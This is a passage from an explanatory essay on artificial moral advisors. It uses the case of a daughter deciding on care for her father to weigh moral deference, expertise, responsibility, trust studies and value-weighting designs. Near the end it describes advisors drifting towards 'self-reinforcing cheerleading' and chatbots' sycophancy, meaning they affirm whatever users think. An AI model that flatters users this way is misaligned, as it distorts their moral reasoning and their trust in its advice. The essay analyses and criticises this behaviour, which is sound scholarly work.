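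*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* gives a Kantian version of the first premise, in which morality requires us to act because it is our duty, not simply because someone told us to. But a person who defers may have a good motive. Nadia consulted the machine because she wants to do right by her father, although she cannot say what makes the move right. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, add that doing the right thing has some value by itself. Nadia's father is just as safe from the gas cooker if she does not understand why the move is right. They also argue that someone whose only moral concern is her own understanding is as much at fault as someone who does not care about it.

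The second premise is true of a bare verdict, but less follows from it than Hills thinks. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a short reply to her, grants that testimony gives us knowledge at best, but denies that we would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony. Relying on testimony may therefore be less than ideal without being bad. A pupil who looks up the answer to an equation can often work back to the method, and Nadia, once told that her promise does not bind her here, can ask what might have released her from it.

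Philosophers also disagree about what moral understanding is. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that it is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much. Nadia, who has bathed and fed her father for years, may understand his situation better than people who could explain it more fluently. If so, even a verdict with an excellent explanation could leave out something she would learn only by spending an afternoon in the care home.

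Landes and colleagues describe two further objections to deference. Iskra Fileva argues that we each owe it to the community to use our own moral judgement, because people who only defer free-ride on others' thinking and leave the authorities unquestioned. This objection is serious if millions consult the same few chatbots, but it has little force against one exhausted daughter who defers once, and Fileva allows exceptions. Robert Howell's objection concerns character. Someone who becomes a vegan solely because a philosopher friend said so acts as a compassionate person would, but not out of compassion. That seems right about the vegan but fits Nadia less well, since she plainly cares about her father and is unsure only what caring for him requires.

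### When deferring seems right

Nadia has an hour to accept a care home's free room for her father. Rodríguez-López and Rueda think that when a matter is too urgent for someone to consider the reasons, it can be wise to follow an expert she has good reason to trust. Nadia can look for the reasons next week. Waiting until she understands them would in practice mean keeping her father at home, because someone else would get the room.

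Knowing that one is biased can also be a reason to defer. Rodríguez-López and Rueda cite the example of a man who reacts to situations in ways that he himself considers wrong once he has calmed down. His friend reacts in ways that the man comes to endorse after a couple of days. The man has good evidence that his friend judges better in the moment, so it would be odd for him to insist on his own judgement. Nadia has a similar reason to doubt herself, because she would sleep better if her father moved out. But she wrote the description of the case, and the machine can correct her bias only if she has not passed it on there. If she mentioned the gas twice and left out her father's good days, even an impartial machine would return a slanted verdict.

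High stakes for other people can also be a reason to defer. Nadia's father bears most of the risk of staying at home, so if she keeps him there while she works out the reasons for herself, he is exposed to that risk so that she can gain understanding. But a mistaken verdict would also harm him badly, so high stakes are a reason to defer only if the machine judges better than she does.

These cases show that it is sometimes acceptable for adults to defer on moral matters. But in each case, deferring leaves Nadia unable to explain her decision. She cannot tell her brother why she broke the promise, or her father why he is there, and "The computer told me to" would not satisfy either of them. She can often work out the reasons later by thinking the matter through, and sometimes she should defer for her father's sake even though she cannot explain why.

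### How to recognise a moral expert

So far we have assumed that Nadia knows the machine is reliable, but it is hard to see how she could know this. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath presents a related problem for moral realists, who believe that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. If some of these facts are hard to discover, we would expect some people to be better at discovering them, and we would expect to defer to those people as we defer to physicists. Yet the idea of a moral expert makes most of us uneasy.

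Part of the explanation is that ethics has no independent check, a problem Demaree-Cotton and colleagues raised about METHAD. To test a moral advisor, a person has to judge whether its verdicts are right, which takes the same ability she wanted help with. Nadia could try the machine on twenty cases whose answers she is sure of. A perfect score would be some evidence, because a machine that classified cruelty as acceptable would fail. But it would show only that the machine's verdicts match hers in easy cases, and she needs help with a hard one.

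*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* instead attributes the unease to the fact that moral deference usually means deferring to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. On this view, morality is not a special case, and it would be proper to defer to a machine with a proven advantage. That advantage would be difficult to prove, however. Cholbi sets out an epistemic and a testimonial condition for moral expertise and argues that neither is independent of moral theory. If he is right, a utilitarian and a Kantian could examine the same machine and disagree about whether it is an expert.

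Rodríguez-López and Rueda are more optimistic. They adopt a broad definition, on which a moral expert either knows what people ought to do or can at least help them see more clearly what they have good moral reasons for doing. They then answer four objections:

- *Ethics has no objective truths to be expert in.* Economics and film criticism also depend on value judgements, and we recognise experts there by the quality of their reasoning.
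- *Moral philosophers disagree.* They often reach the same conclusion from different theories, and where they do not, we can consult several, as we do with doctors.
- *Everyone is already a moral expert.* Everyone makes moral judgements, but some people make them better than others.
- *Deferring gives up one's autonomy.* A patient who follows a doctor's advice has still chosen the doctor and chosen to follow the advice.

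These replies make a good case that moral experts exist, but recognising one remains harder. Rodríguez-López and Rueda suggest looking at how often a candidate answers moral questions correctly and whether the people who followed its advice now lead better moral lives. Both tests require somebody to judge what is correct or better, so they run into McGrath's problem. Their other suggestion, that ordinary people can recognise a good argument, is more useful, but someone who accepts a verdict because she finds the argument good is no longer deferring. The man with the calm friend is an exception, because he can check his friend's verdict against his own later judgement. This helps people who judge badly when they are angry or tired, but not those who would still be unsure when calm and rested.

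Rodríguez-López and Rueda defend a particular machine, Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant. They argue that it could qualify as an expert without understanding anything itself, provided that it helps its users understand by pointing out ambiguous concepts and faulty reasoning. They do not extend their defence of deference to this assistant, since it gives users no verdict to defer to. They also think that uncritical deference to even the best system would be undesirable. Their title therefore suggests more support for verdict-giving advisors than their argument provides. May, a researcher quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), objects to calling an AI model a moral expert because the label presumes an ability that nobody has a test for.

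### Authority machines and inspiration machines

Landes and colleagues look for a way to learn from a machine without having to establish that it is an expert. In their example, Rahij notices that it is raining. He can tell Sonja, who takes his word for it, or he can point out of the window so that she sees for herself. She learns the same fact either way, but if she looks, her knowledge depends on her own eyes rather than on Rahij's reliability. Landes and colleagues call this second way of learning inspiration. An inspiration machine directs users to something they can see for themselves, whereas users of an authority machine take its word.

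Inspiration can work even when the source is unreliable or insincere. For example, Rahij often jokes that Sonja, a biologist, has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. She did not need to trust him, because she could check. Nadia could likewise learn from a language model whose moral reliability nobody has established. This avoids much of McGrath's problem, but not all of it, because a bad argument can persuade even someone who examines it carefully.

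Landes and colleagues then ask when advice makes someone a better person. Under the minimal definition of moral enhancement they use, a person improves if she becomes more disposed to do what she ought to do for its own sake. Threats, rewards and bare verdicts can all produce the right act without changing this disposition. To test for improvement, they ask what happens when the person no longer has the machine. If Nadia had followed an authority machine for a year and then lost it, she would be no better at such decisions than before, and possibly worse if her own judgement had weakened from disuse. If the machine had instead helped her see what her promise was for, she would keep that insight.

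The step from understanding to motivation is the weak part of this account. A person can see exactly why she ought to visit her father every day and still not go. Landes and colleagues expect that reflection will make people more sensitive to what matters, and so better motivated. This is plausible, but they do not test it. They also judge advice only by what it does for the user. Nadia's father needs to be safe tonight, and a verdict may be the most useful thing she could get even if it does not improve her character.

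Inspiration machines are also hard to design. They need enough credibility for people to take their points seriously, but not so much that people simply believe them. Sonja laughs when Rahij asks whether she ran the right tests, but she has reason to go back to her data when Billy, a colleague trained in statistics, asks the same question. Landes and colleagues admit that an inspiration machine also goes against people's expectation that an artificial assistant will make choices easier.

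### Who answers for bad advice

Suppose Nadia follows the machine's advice and the advice is bad. The machine recommended this care home without asking about staffing. Two carers look after forty residents at night, and in the second week her father gets up in the dark, falls and breaks his hip.

One way to decide who is responsible is a test based on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which sets four conditions. An agent is morally responsible for an outcome if it

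- caused the outcome through an action that it started and controlled,
- acted on its own intention and without coercion,
- knew the relevant circumstances, and
- could weigh the moral significance of what it was doing.

An artificial advisor appears to fail all four. Nadia set the purpose and signed the admission form. The system's training and her instructions determined its aims. It had only the information she had given it. For Aristotle, weighing what matters takes practical wisdom, which people acquire through experience of making choices. On this view, the responsibility lies entirely with human beings.

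The first condition is weak because it would also excuse a human friend who gave careless advice. The friend did not sign the form either, yet most of us would blame the friend. The third is weaker than it was, because current chatbots can ask follow-up questions and look up inspection reports. The fourth is the strongest, because a friend could have appreciated what a fall would mean for an old man, and it is at least doubtful that a chatbot can.

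Nadia's own responsibility depends on what she could have found out. Aristotle excuses ignorance only when the person could not reasonably have known better. Nadia therefore has a good excuse if the home lied about its night staff, but a poor one if the figures were in the brochure and she did not read it because the system's verdict was worded confidently. Good advice can even increase her responsibility. If the advice had included the risks and a suggestion to ask about night staffing, she would have been better placed to choose well than with a bare verdict, and more to blame if she ignored it.

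Nadia's responsibility does not reduce the developers', because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided. A company whose system gives confident verdicts on care homes without asking about the staff may well have to answer for that. Wasserziehr warns in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that the more we treat these systems as moral agents, the easier it becomes for their developers to dodge responsibility.

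People are inconsistent about blaming AI. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* reports that people do not treat AI as a true moral agent and shift the blame to the humans who designed it. *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine* cites studies in which people did blame AI, including when it suited them, and suggests that machines are convenient targets because they do not suffer the consequences of blame that a person would. Whether people blame an AI may depend partly on how much of a mind they think it has.

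### Whether people trust artificial advisors

Other people might also judge Nadia more harshly for asking a machine. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies that tested this with 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom.

In the first study, 1,008 people each read two dilemmas, with advice on each from a different advisor. Both advisors were human for some people and AI for the rest. In one type of dilemma, a death was the means of saving others, as when someone must smother a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding a group in hiding. In the other type, the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas away from several patients and towards one person. Advisors either recommended the sacrifice for the greater good or rejected it because killing is wrong.

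The second study, with 1,030 people, kept the first type of dilemma and replaced the second with choices between helping more people and helping someone close. In one, a woman has planned a week of building houses for charity, but her mother is lonely and housebound after an operation.

Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7. The table shows the standardised effect of having a human advisor instead of an AI one. Myers and Everett treated an effect of 0.3 as small to medium when planning the studies.

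| Rating | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the advisor | +0.12 | +0.29 |
| Willingness to trust the advisor on other issues | +0.25 | +0.29 |
| Blame for someone who follows the advice | −0.22 | −0.11 |

People trusted AI advisors less than human advisors who gave the same advice, and they placed more blame on those who followed the AI. The effects were modest, and average trust in the AI advisors was still above the midpoint of the scale.

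The content of the advice also affected trust. In the first study, people trusted utilitarian advisors less when the death was a means and more when it was a side effect. In the second, they trusted non-utilitarian advisors more in both types of dilemma, with an effect of 0.42. Agreement with the advice explained some of this, because in dilemmas between the greater good and a person close by, only 22% of participants themselves favoured the greater good. Once Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, the distrust of utilitarians disappeared in these dilemmas, but a small effect remained in the dilemmas about killing.

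People also expected AI to be utilitarian. In the second study, non-utilitarian advice surprised them more when it came from an AI. In the last two studies, with 189 and 377 people, the advisors were unlabelled and participants guessed which were human. The larger study used a scenario in which an armed man will blow up a building unless an employee kills a colleague, and the number of people to be saved rises from five to about 1,000. Almost half the participants (48.5%) thought the advisor that always recommended the killing was the most likely to be an AI. Participants most trusted the advisor that always rejected the killing, although Myers and Everett had predicted that they would place more trust in one that changed its answer when 1,000 lives were at stake.

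In each of the first two studies, people who agreed with a human advisor expected to agree with that advisor again, while people who agreed with an AI were more inclined to treat its good advice as a fluke.

These ratings were of brief written advice on mostly extreme dilemmas, and no participant talked with an advisor or had to act on its advice. Such trust may not predict behaviour. *Robots in the moral loop* notes that people often accept AI advice when the stakes are high, even though they judge humans more morally trustworthy. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found AI advice as persuasive as human advice, although people trusted it less.

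The ratings are also not evidence of which advisors deserve trust. Myers and Everett worry that developers who want popular systems could make them avoid utilitarian advice even when it is right. They also suggest that an AI might raise options that a person would be reluctant to mention. In the second study's dilemmas about killing, recommending the sacrifice reduced trust in human advisors more than in AI ones. A neighbour afraid of sounding cold might not tell Nadia that her husband's and daughter's welfare could outweigh her promise, whereas a chatbot could mention it and lose less trust. But her choice is more like the one between the charity and the lonely mother, where the AI advisors had no such advantage.

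## Advisors that apply the user's own values

A principle-applying advisor lets Nadia decide how much her promise counts against her father's safety and her family's exhaustion, then works out what follows. This division of labour seems sensible because Nadia knows what she cares about, while a machine is better at collecting facts and doing calculations. But it requires her to know her values precisely enough for a machine to use them, and to have the right values.

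### Ranking values and choosing an outlook

Savulescu and Maslen's system recommends whatever best fits the user's ranking of listed values. They were answering critics who think moral enhancement is doomed because people cannot agree on a single account of right action. They reply that this disagreement is at most a problem for some biomedical methods. A drug that increases trust pushes everyone who takes it in the same direction, but an advisor can work from each person's values, so a pacifist and an army officer could both use one.

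Giubilini and Savulescu point out that many people have no moral theory and would find it hard to give a machine exact instructions. They suggest that such a user could choose a ready-made version of the advisor, for example if they want to be a good Catholic but do not know which principles apply to the case. Alternatively, the advisor could ask what the user thinks is right in various circumstances and work out a set of rules that fits the answers.

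After that, the advisor works much like a phone app that finds restaurants. It takes in information about the surroundings, builds a model of them, searches the model using the user's criteria and returns a result. Adding a moral criterion, such as meat only from non-intensive farms, changes what the app looks for but not how it works. When Giubilini and Savulescu wrote, the Humane Eating Project in the United States already had an app of this kind. The proposed advisor could also rank options by how well they meet the user's standards and take account of other people's values, for example by reminding someone booking a table that their partner is vegetarian.

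That last feature is harder to apply to Nadia's case, because her father can live in only one place, whereas a restaurant can serve two diets at one table. If her husband ranks their daughter's needs first and Nadia ranks her promise first, somebody has to decide whose ranking counts for more.

Choosing an outlook also leaves more of the interpretation to the advisor's programmers than ranking a list of values does. If Nadia picks the Catholic version, she gets the programmers' interpretation of the commandment to honour one's parents, and Catholics disagree about what it requires of a daughter in her position. If she ranks the values herself, she also has to interpret them.

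### The ideal observer

Giubilini and Savulescu based their advisor on the ideal observer, an imaginary judge that the philosopher Roderick Firth used in 1952 to explain what moral statements mean. On his theory, calling an act wrong means that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with disapproval. Critics objected that no human could be such an observer. Giubilini and Savulescu think software could help people come closer to a modified version of this ideal.

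| Firth's ideal observer | Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor |
| --- | --- |
| Knows every non-moral fact | Gathers only the facts that the user's criteria make relevant |
| Can picture and use all these facts at once | Processes far more of the relevant facts than a person could |
| Disinterested: gives nobody priority just for being who they are | The same, unless the user instructs it otherwise |
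| Dispassionate | The same, though it can advise on which emotions to encourage |
| Consistent | The same: identical criteria and facts produce identical advice |
| Otherwise like a normal human being | Not like one, but a normal human being uses it |
| Absolutist: its judgements do not refer to anyone's own views | Relativist: its advice depends on the user's principles |

Firth made his observer omniscient because specifying which facts were morally relevant would have assumed part of what he was trying to define. A working advisor cannot consider everything, so it needs some test of relevance, and Giubilini and Savulescu have the user supply it. The advisor therefore shares the user's blind spots. If Nadia does not list her daughter's education among the things that matter, nothing directs the advisor to check the school reports.

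Giving up absolutism makes the advice conditional on the user's principles. Firth's observer would simply disapprove of moving Nadia's father, or not, but the advisor's recommendations all have the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". Nadia could accept that statement and still not know what to do, because she might doubt the principles, and an unwelcome recommendation can be a reason to reject one of them.

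Critics also complained that Firth's observer left out emotion. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that, in moral judgement, emotions stand in for calculations that are too long to do in one's head and draw attention to things that may matter. Disgust, for instance, can alert people to antisocial behaviour, but it also leads some to condemn homosexuality. They argue that an advisor could do the calculations and draw attention to what may matter without the bias. They admit that it could not replace emotion everywhere, because users may need feelings to endorse the advice and certainly need them to act on it.

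Their claim about attention is doubtful. Nadia may feel uneasy when she imagines her father waking up in a strange room, and that unease may be the first sign that her list of values is incomplete. An advisor that searches only for what is on the list would not give her that sign.

### Putting numbers on Nadia's values

The simplest way to turn values into a recommendation is a weighted sum. Each value gets a value weight, a number stating how much it counts against the others, and the weights add up to 1. Each option gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it serves each value. The system multiplies scores by weights and adds up the results. Suppose Nadia gives her promise most of the weight:

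| | Promise | Father's safety | Family's needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nadia's stated weight | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Score for home care | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Score for the care home | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Home care: (0.6 × 1.0) + (0.25 × 0.3) + (0.15 × 0.2) = 0.705

Care home: (0.6 × 0) + (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.15 × 0.8) = 0.345

The advisor recommends home care by a wide margin, but this depends on the promise's weight of 0.6. If that weight is instead *w*, and the rest is still split 5 to 3 between safety and family, home care scores *w* + 0.2625(1 − *w*) and the care home scores 0.8625(1 − *w*). The two scores are equal when *w* is 0.375, and the care home scores higher when *w* is below that.

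A ranking alone would not determine the result. Nadia's weights put the promise first, safety second and family third, but so do weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, with which the care home wins by 0.546 to 0.522. A system that asks only for a ranking therefore needs a rule for turning it into weights, and in a case like this the rule could decide the outcome.

Nadia gave her promise a weight of 0.6 because it mattered most to her, but in this choice that weight also makes the promise override her other two values completely, which she may not have intended. Home care gets full marks for the promise and the care home gets none, which puts home care 0.6 ahead. The other two values have a combined weight of only 0.4, so they can never close the gap. The advisor would recommend home care even if it were as dangerous as possible and the care home were perfectly safe.

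The scores matter as much as the weights. The care home gets 0 for the promise because she promised never to use one. But if her father asked for the promise because he was afraid of being abandoned, she could keep much of it by visiting every day. With her weights unchanged, the care home wins once its score for the promise rises above 0.6. Somebody therefore has to make a moral judgement about whether the promise was mainly to avoid care homes or not to abandon him, even though on the screen this would look like filling in a form.

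### Which weights are hers

Suppose the advisor also has a record of how Nadia has acted in the past. She once promised her father that he could keep driving, but she sold his car after he hit two parked vans. She promised him a week at the seaside and cancelled it when her daughter was ill. The advisor calculates the weights that best fit choices like these, which are 0.3 for promises, 0.4 for his safety and 0.3 for the family's needs.

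Home care: (0.3 × 1.0) + (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.48

Care home: (0.3 × 0) + (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.60

The care home now wins, although the options and their scores are the same as before.

One reason to trust the inferred weights is that Nadia acted on them when doing so required a sacrifice. She gave up nothing by typing 0.6 into a box, and may have typed it out of guilt. But past choices also reflect tiredness, fear and lack of money. A man who shouts at his children every evening does not necessarily value shouting. If Nadia thinks selling the car was a mistake, the advisor has counted a choice she regrets as evidence of what she values.

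Different methods of finding out a person's values can also give different answers. O'Neill and colleagues list questionnaires, follow-up questions to fill gaps, inference from behaviour, comparison with other people's behaviour, and feedback on the system's recommendations. Comparison also makes it less clear whose values the advisor is applying. If it knows little about Nadia and fills the gaps with what similar daughters chose, some of the weights it treats as hers come from strangers.

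Even if Nadia could establish which weights are hers, she would still have to ask whether they are right. O'Neill and colleagues distinguish between bringing someone's judgements into line with their core values and improving those judgements outright. If a person's values are badly mistaken, an advisor that does the first may make their judgements worse.

### A language model trained on its user

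Giubilini and Savulescu have since moved away from asking for values in advance. With colleagues, they criticise earlier proposals, including their own 2017 advisor, for treating a person's morality as fixed. They think choices shape a person's values as well as express them. For example, an environmentalist deciding whether to fly to visit her family has to know which of the two commitments is more central to who she is, and she may not find out until she chooses.

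iSAGE, short for "individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics", is a proposed system of this kind. A developer would fine-tune a large language model on material the user had selected, such as questionnaire answers and transcripts of conversations about dilemmas. When the user asked for advice, the system would reply that someone who has made choices like theirs puts certain values above others and would therefore probably choose a particular option. The reply would also include the system's level of confidence and the factors it had relied on.

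Their example is Alex, who cares about her family and rings her parents every week. She takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE would detect from her calendar and email that the gaps between her visits were growing, and it could suggest video calls before her next trips. It could also show her that her career had become a higher priority relative to her family over the past year, so that she could ask herself whether she wanted this.

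Used in this way, the system could show Nadia both sets of weights and point out that they conflict, without choosing between them. That seems more helpful than silently replacing one with the other, but knowing about the conflict would not tell her which to change. Giubilini and colleagues say that people can restore agreement by changing either their ideals or their conduct, so Nadia could either live up to her promises or stop thinking of herself as someone who puts them first.

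Predicting what a user will do is different from advising her. If Nadia has always given in to whoever complained loudest, an accurate model would predict that she will do so again, but her past behaviour is not a reason to do it. The prediction becomes useful only when she asks whether she wants to be someone who acts this way. Giubilini and colleagues intend the system to prompt this kind of question.

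In 2024 Giubilini and colleagues presented iSAGE as hypothetical, but cited evidence that language models could do related tasks. In one study, models judged people's preferences from descriptions of them with over 80% accuracy when the models reported high confidence. None of the studies tested personalised moral guidance. Giubilini and colleagues also raise several worries about their own proposal. An environmentalist who learns how far she falls short might give up instead of trying harder, and a model's picture of a person might become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The system could also use only recorded information, so it would have Nadia's emails to care agencies but no trace of the hours she has spent sitting on her father's bed at night.

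The data would be dangerous if the wrong people obtained it. O'Neill and colleagues imagine a landlord who wants to know whether a tenant respects property, or someone who wants to know whether their fiancée secretly thinks occasional cheating is not so bad. Employers, divorce lawyers and governments would be interested too. Giubilini and colleagues suggest running the model on the user's own computer, which would reduce the risk of leaks but would not stop a spouse or a court from demanding to see the results.

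### Correcting judgements for ignorance and bias

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) begins with a real surgeon who learned at three in the morning that a kidney donor had died and had only a few minutes to decide which of his patients should get the kidney. He was half asleep, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a five-step method for building an AI that predicts how such a person would judge if he were informed, clear-headed and impartial.

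1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Remove vague and repeated answers, add features that ethicists consider relevant, and check the list with new participants.
3. Describe pairs of patients for whom the features conflict, and ask who should get the kidney. One patient might be younger, for example, and the other have more children. Participants may also choose to flip a coin.
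4. Use machine learning to find the model that best predicts each person's choices, and test it on choices that it has not seen.
5. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

Participants never have to state a weight. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg found people better at naming the features that matter than at reporting how much each should count, which is a good reason to distrust Nadia's weight of 0.6. The coin flips show which differences a participant considers too small to matter. The number of possible conflicts grows exponentially with the number of features, so researchers can ask only about the most informative ones.

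In early surveys, nearly everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and likelihood of success should count, and the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. Most also wanted smoking and alcohol or drug abuse to count. Respondents disagreed about criminal records and the number of dependants.

The correction step develops an idea from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in 1976 that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. To measure the effect of ignorance, researchers can give participants different amounts of information and see how their choices change. To detect confusion, they can describe each patient by three, six or nine features. If a feature matters a lot only when there are nine, the participant may be confused, although Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that the feature's importance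 might really depend on the others. To reduce bias, researchers leave out features such as race. They then compare the chances of black and white patients who are otherwise alike, to check whether other information, such as postcodes, acts as a proxy for race.

The surgeon would still make the decision. If the model's answer matched his own, he could be more confident. If it didn't, he would have a reason to think again or, if there was time, to consult the hospital's ethics committee.

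Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's proposal also derives from Firth's ideal observer, but they start from the person's own judgements and try to remove the distortions. They treat the corrected judgements as evidence of what is right, not as its definition. They say this imposes no outside standard, because people already accept that ignorance and bias make judgements worse.

A similar method might help Nadia. When she was rested, the advisor could describe twenty other families to her and ask what each should do. If she had never been inside a modern care home, it could suggest that she visit one, then ask again. She would have more reason to regard the resulting weights as her own than the figures she typed in or those inferred from her worst weeks.

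However, Nadia and the advisor would have to agree on what counts as a bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count favouritism towards family and friends as one. A surgeon who gives a kidney to his favourite patient is clearly biased. Nadia's special concern for her father is different, because a good daughter would have it. If the method uses only standards that Nadia accepts, it should leave that concern alone and correct for her wish to sleep. But then she has to judge which of her feelings are biases, and that judgement could be biased too.

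The kidney method also gives reason to doubt the weighted sum. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg mock the idea of subtracting a patient's fault from his dependants as if both were measured in kilograms. Having five children may count in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if he has a conviction for child abuse. In Nadia's case, the promise might weigh less if her father has forgotten it, or more if the only home with a free room is a bad one. A single fixed weight for each feature cannot represent these interactions. Machine learning might capture some of them, though Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not expect it to capture them all.

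They also propose combining many people's models into one group model, as part of what they call "artificial improved democracy". This makes sense for a public hospital, since the public pays for it. A group model would suit Nadia less, because its advice would reflect her neighbours' values.

### Whether this type of advisor respects autonomy

Giubilini and Savulescu claim that their advisor would respect and even increase people's moral autonomy, because it would let them put their own moral outlook into practice as well as possible. The claim is convincing for the person with the empty cup, who has decided to recycle it and lacks only a fact about the bins. But Nadia has most of the facts and lacks a settled view of how much her promise should count, which she has to give the advisor before it starts.

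Lara and Deckers object that the user remains too passive. After choosing the values, she only has to accept or reject the result, and she does not need to understand how her values led to it. Landes and colleagues add that users may feel their moral work is over once they have configured the advisor. People tend to think their own values are superior to other people's, so they may trust a machine more if it runs on those values. According to Lara and Deckers, even Savulescu and Maslen accept that their system might encourage deference at the expense of "deeper reflection".

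Liu and colleagues share the worry about passivity but think users have more choices than it suggests. Users can, for example, ignore the advice or get a second opinion. They also choose the advisor, which is itself a moral decision. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he asks a priest, he already has some idea of what the priest will say, so by choosing the priest he has partly chosen the answer. Likewise, Nadia cannot pick the Catholic version and then disclaim responsibility for getting Catholic advice. But this shows only that she is responsible for her decision, not that she has thought much about it.

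A better defence is that the calculation can help her think about her own values. She can lower the promise's weight until the recommendation changes at 0.375, then ask whether she believes the promise deserves more than that. She may also notice that a weight of 0.6 makes the promise absolute and ask whether she meant it to be. This is the kind of moral work that Lara and Deckers think the design leaves out. But the design doesn't make her do it, and when she is tired she will probably just read the recommendation.

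Liu and colleagues also object on Kantian grounds. Autonomy in Kant's sense means governing oneself by one's own reason, and they argue that an advisor's user is instead taking advice from an outside expert that has "a transient and noisy snapshot" of her values. On its own, this objection seems too strict, because someone who follows a shopping list she wrote yesterday is still governing herself.

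The objection is stronger when other people have influenced the snapshot. O'Neill and colleagues argue that no advisor can be fully personal, because designers decide which options to present and in what order, and order affects what people choose. Wording can matter too. If a list of values includes "loyalty" but not "keeping promises", Nadia may rank loyalty first when she means keeping promises, and get advice based on a slightly different value. She would also struggle to tell whether a surprising recommendation followed from her own values or from a design decision she knew nothing about.

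### The echo chamber

Lara and Deckers also object that the system recommends whatever fits the user's values without encouraging her to question them. She can change the ranking at any time, but they doubt that she will, because people are often reluctant to change their values and may be even more reluctant when a reliable machine has based its advice on those values.

Liu and colleagues think the effect could be worse than stagnation. People tend to accept information that suits their outlook and attack information that does not, and studies cited by Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with AI recommendations. An advisor that learns from its user's reactions would then drift towards what she likes to hear. Suppose Nadia rejects the care home, and the advisor responds by giving her promise more weight. When she later asks about a single week of respite care, it recommends against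 that as well, and she takes this as confirmation that she was right. Liu and colleagues call the result "self-reinforcing cheerleading" and fear that it could deepen moral divisions across a whole society. They also point out that companies competing for users would have a reason to build such advisors. Chatbots already show a related fault called sycophancy, a tendency to affirm what the user thinks or has done.

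Giubilini and Savulescu's main reply is that users will sometimes dislike the advice, and that this conflict will push them towards reflective equilibrium. Liu and colleagues answer that the advisor gives people no incentive to reflect. A user who dislikes the advice can simply reject it, and her reasons for doing so may be distorted by the same biases the advisor was meant to correct.

Giubilini and Savulescu consider moral relativism indefensible and regard the relativist advisor as a practical first step. They imagine later versions that could suggest other values, report what admired moral leaders did in similar situations and perhaps even try to persuade the user. Giubilini and colleagues similarly propose letting iSAGE consult a model of a favourite philosopher, such as Peter Singer or Michael Sandel. These additions would make an echo chamber less likely, although a user's favourite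 philosopher may be one who agrees with her. The more an advisor tries to change its user's values, the harder it is to defend it on the grounds that it only applies them.

### Principles that the advisor must refuse

An advisor that accepts any principles would also help users follow harmful ones. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore propose "moral filters", basic limits that a group of moral experts would help to set. For example, the advisor might never recommend killing or stealing. But someone would have to decide what the filters block, and the design was appealing because it seemed to avoid such decisions about which morality is correct. Liu and colleagues object that any choice of filters favours some moral principles over others.

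Giubilini and Savulescu reply that liberal societies already do this. They protect people's lives and require tolerance even when some citizens' morality disagrees, and they justify this by the need for different people to live together. On this view, a filter needs a political justification, which doesn't depend on first settling whether moral truths are objective. This answer works well for murder and theft, but less well for questions on which liberal societies are themselves divided. A filter against any advice that might shorten a life could stop Nadia from asking whether her father should be resuscitated if his heart stops, but a filter that allowed the question would offend some users of the Catholic version.

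Exceptions to moral rules are another difficulty. Liu and colleagues note that a rule against racial discrimination could clash with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses, and that a rule against all violence would give the wrong answer when somebody has to tackle an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu had already accepted that killing or stealing is sometimes right. They say that such cases are very rare, that users would know the advisor could not help with them, and that those users would be no worse off than without one. They also hope that better software will recognise the exceptions.

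Liu and colleagues answer that moral values conflict every day. Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different principles. Exceptions to that filter are rare because most people never have to consider killing anyone, but exceptions to the user's own principles are common. Nadia's promise never to use a care home may be one.

Language models make exceptions easier to handle. Nadia could tell a chatbot that promises bind her unless keeping them puts someone in serious danger, and it could apply this rule to the gas cooker even if no one had defined "serious danger" in advance. But the chatbot would have to judge how much danger is serious, and if she has not told it, that judgement will come from its training rather than from her.

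### Values that change

If people rebuild their values to suit the situation, as Liu and colleagues argue, an advisor with fixed settings will stop matching its user's values. A person who watches the video of George Floyd's murder may give racial justice much more weight than they did an hour earlier. People often recognise such a change only after it has happened, so they may act on outdated advice before they update their settings. There is also no moment when a person is free of bias and can enter their "true" values.

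People can also be wrong about how their own judgement works. Many assume that praise and blame follow the same rules, but Liu and colleagues cite research suggesting that blame depends heavily on whether someone caused and intended the harm, while praise depends more on motive. A user who asked an advisor to treat the two alike would get advice that felt wrong. Liu and colleagues think people need this flexibility in moral judgement to respond to new situations, and in 2022 they thought that an advisor able to match it would amount to artificial general intelligence. The personalised model that Giubilini and colleagues propose is partly an answer to them, since it would follow a person's values as they change.

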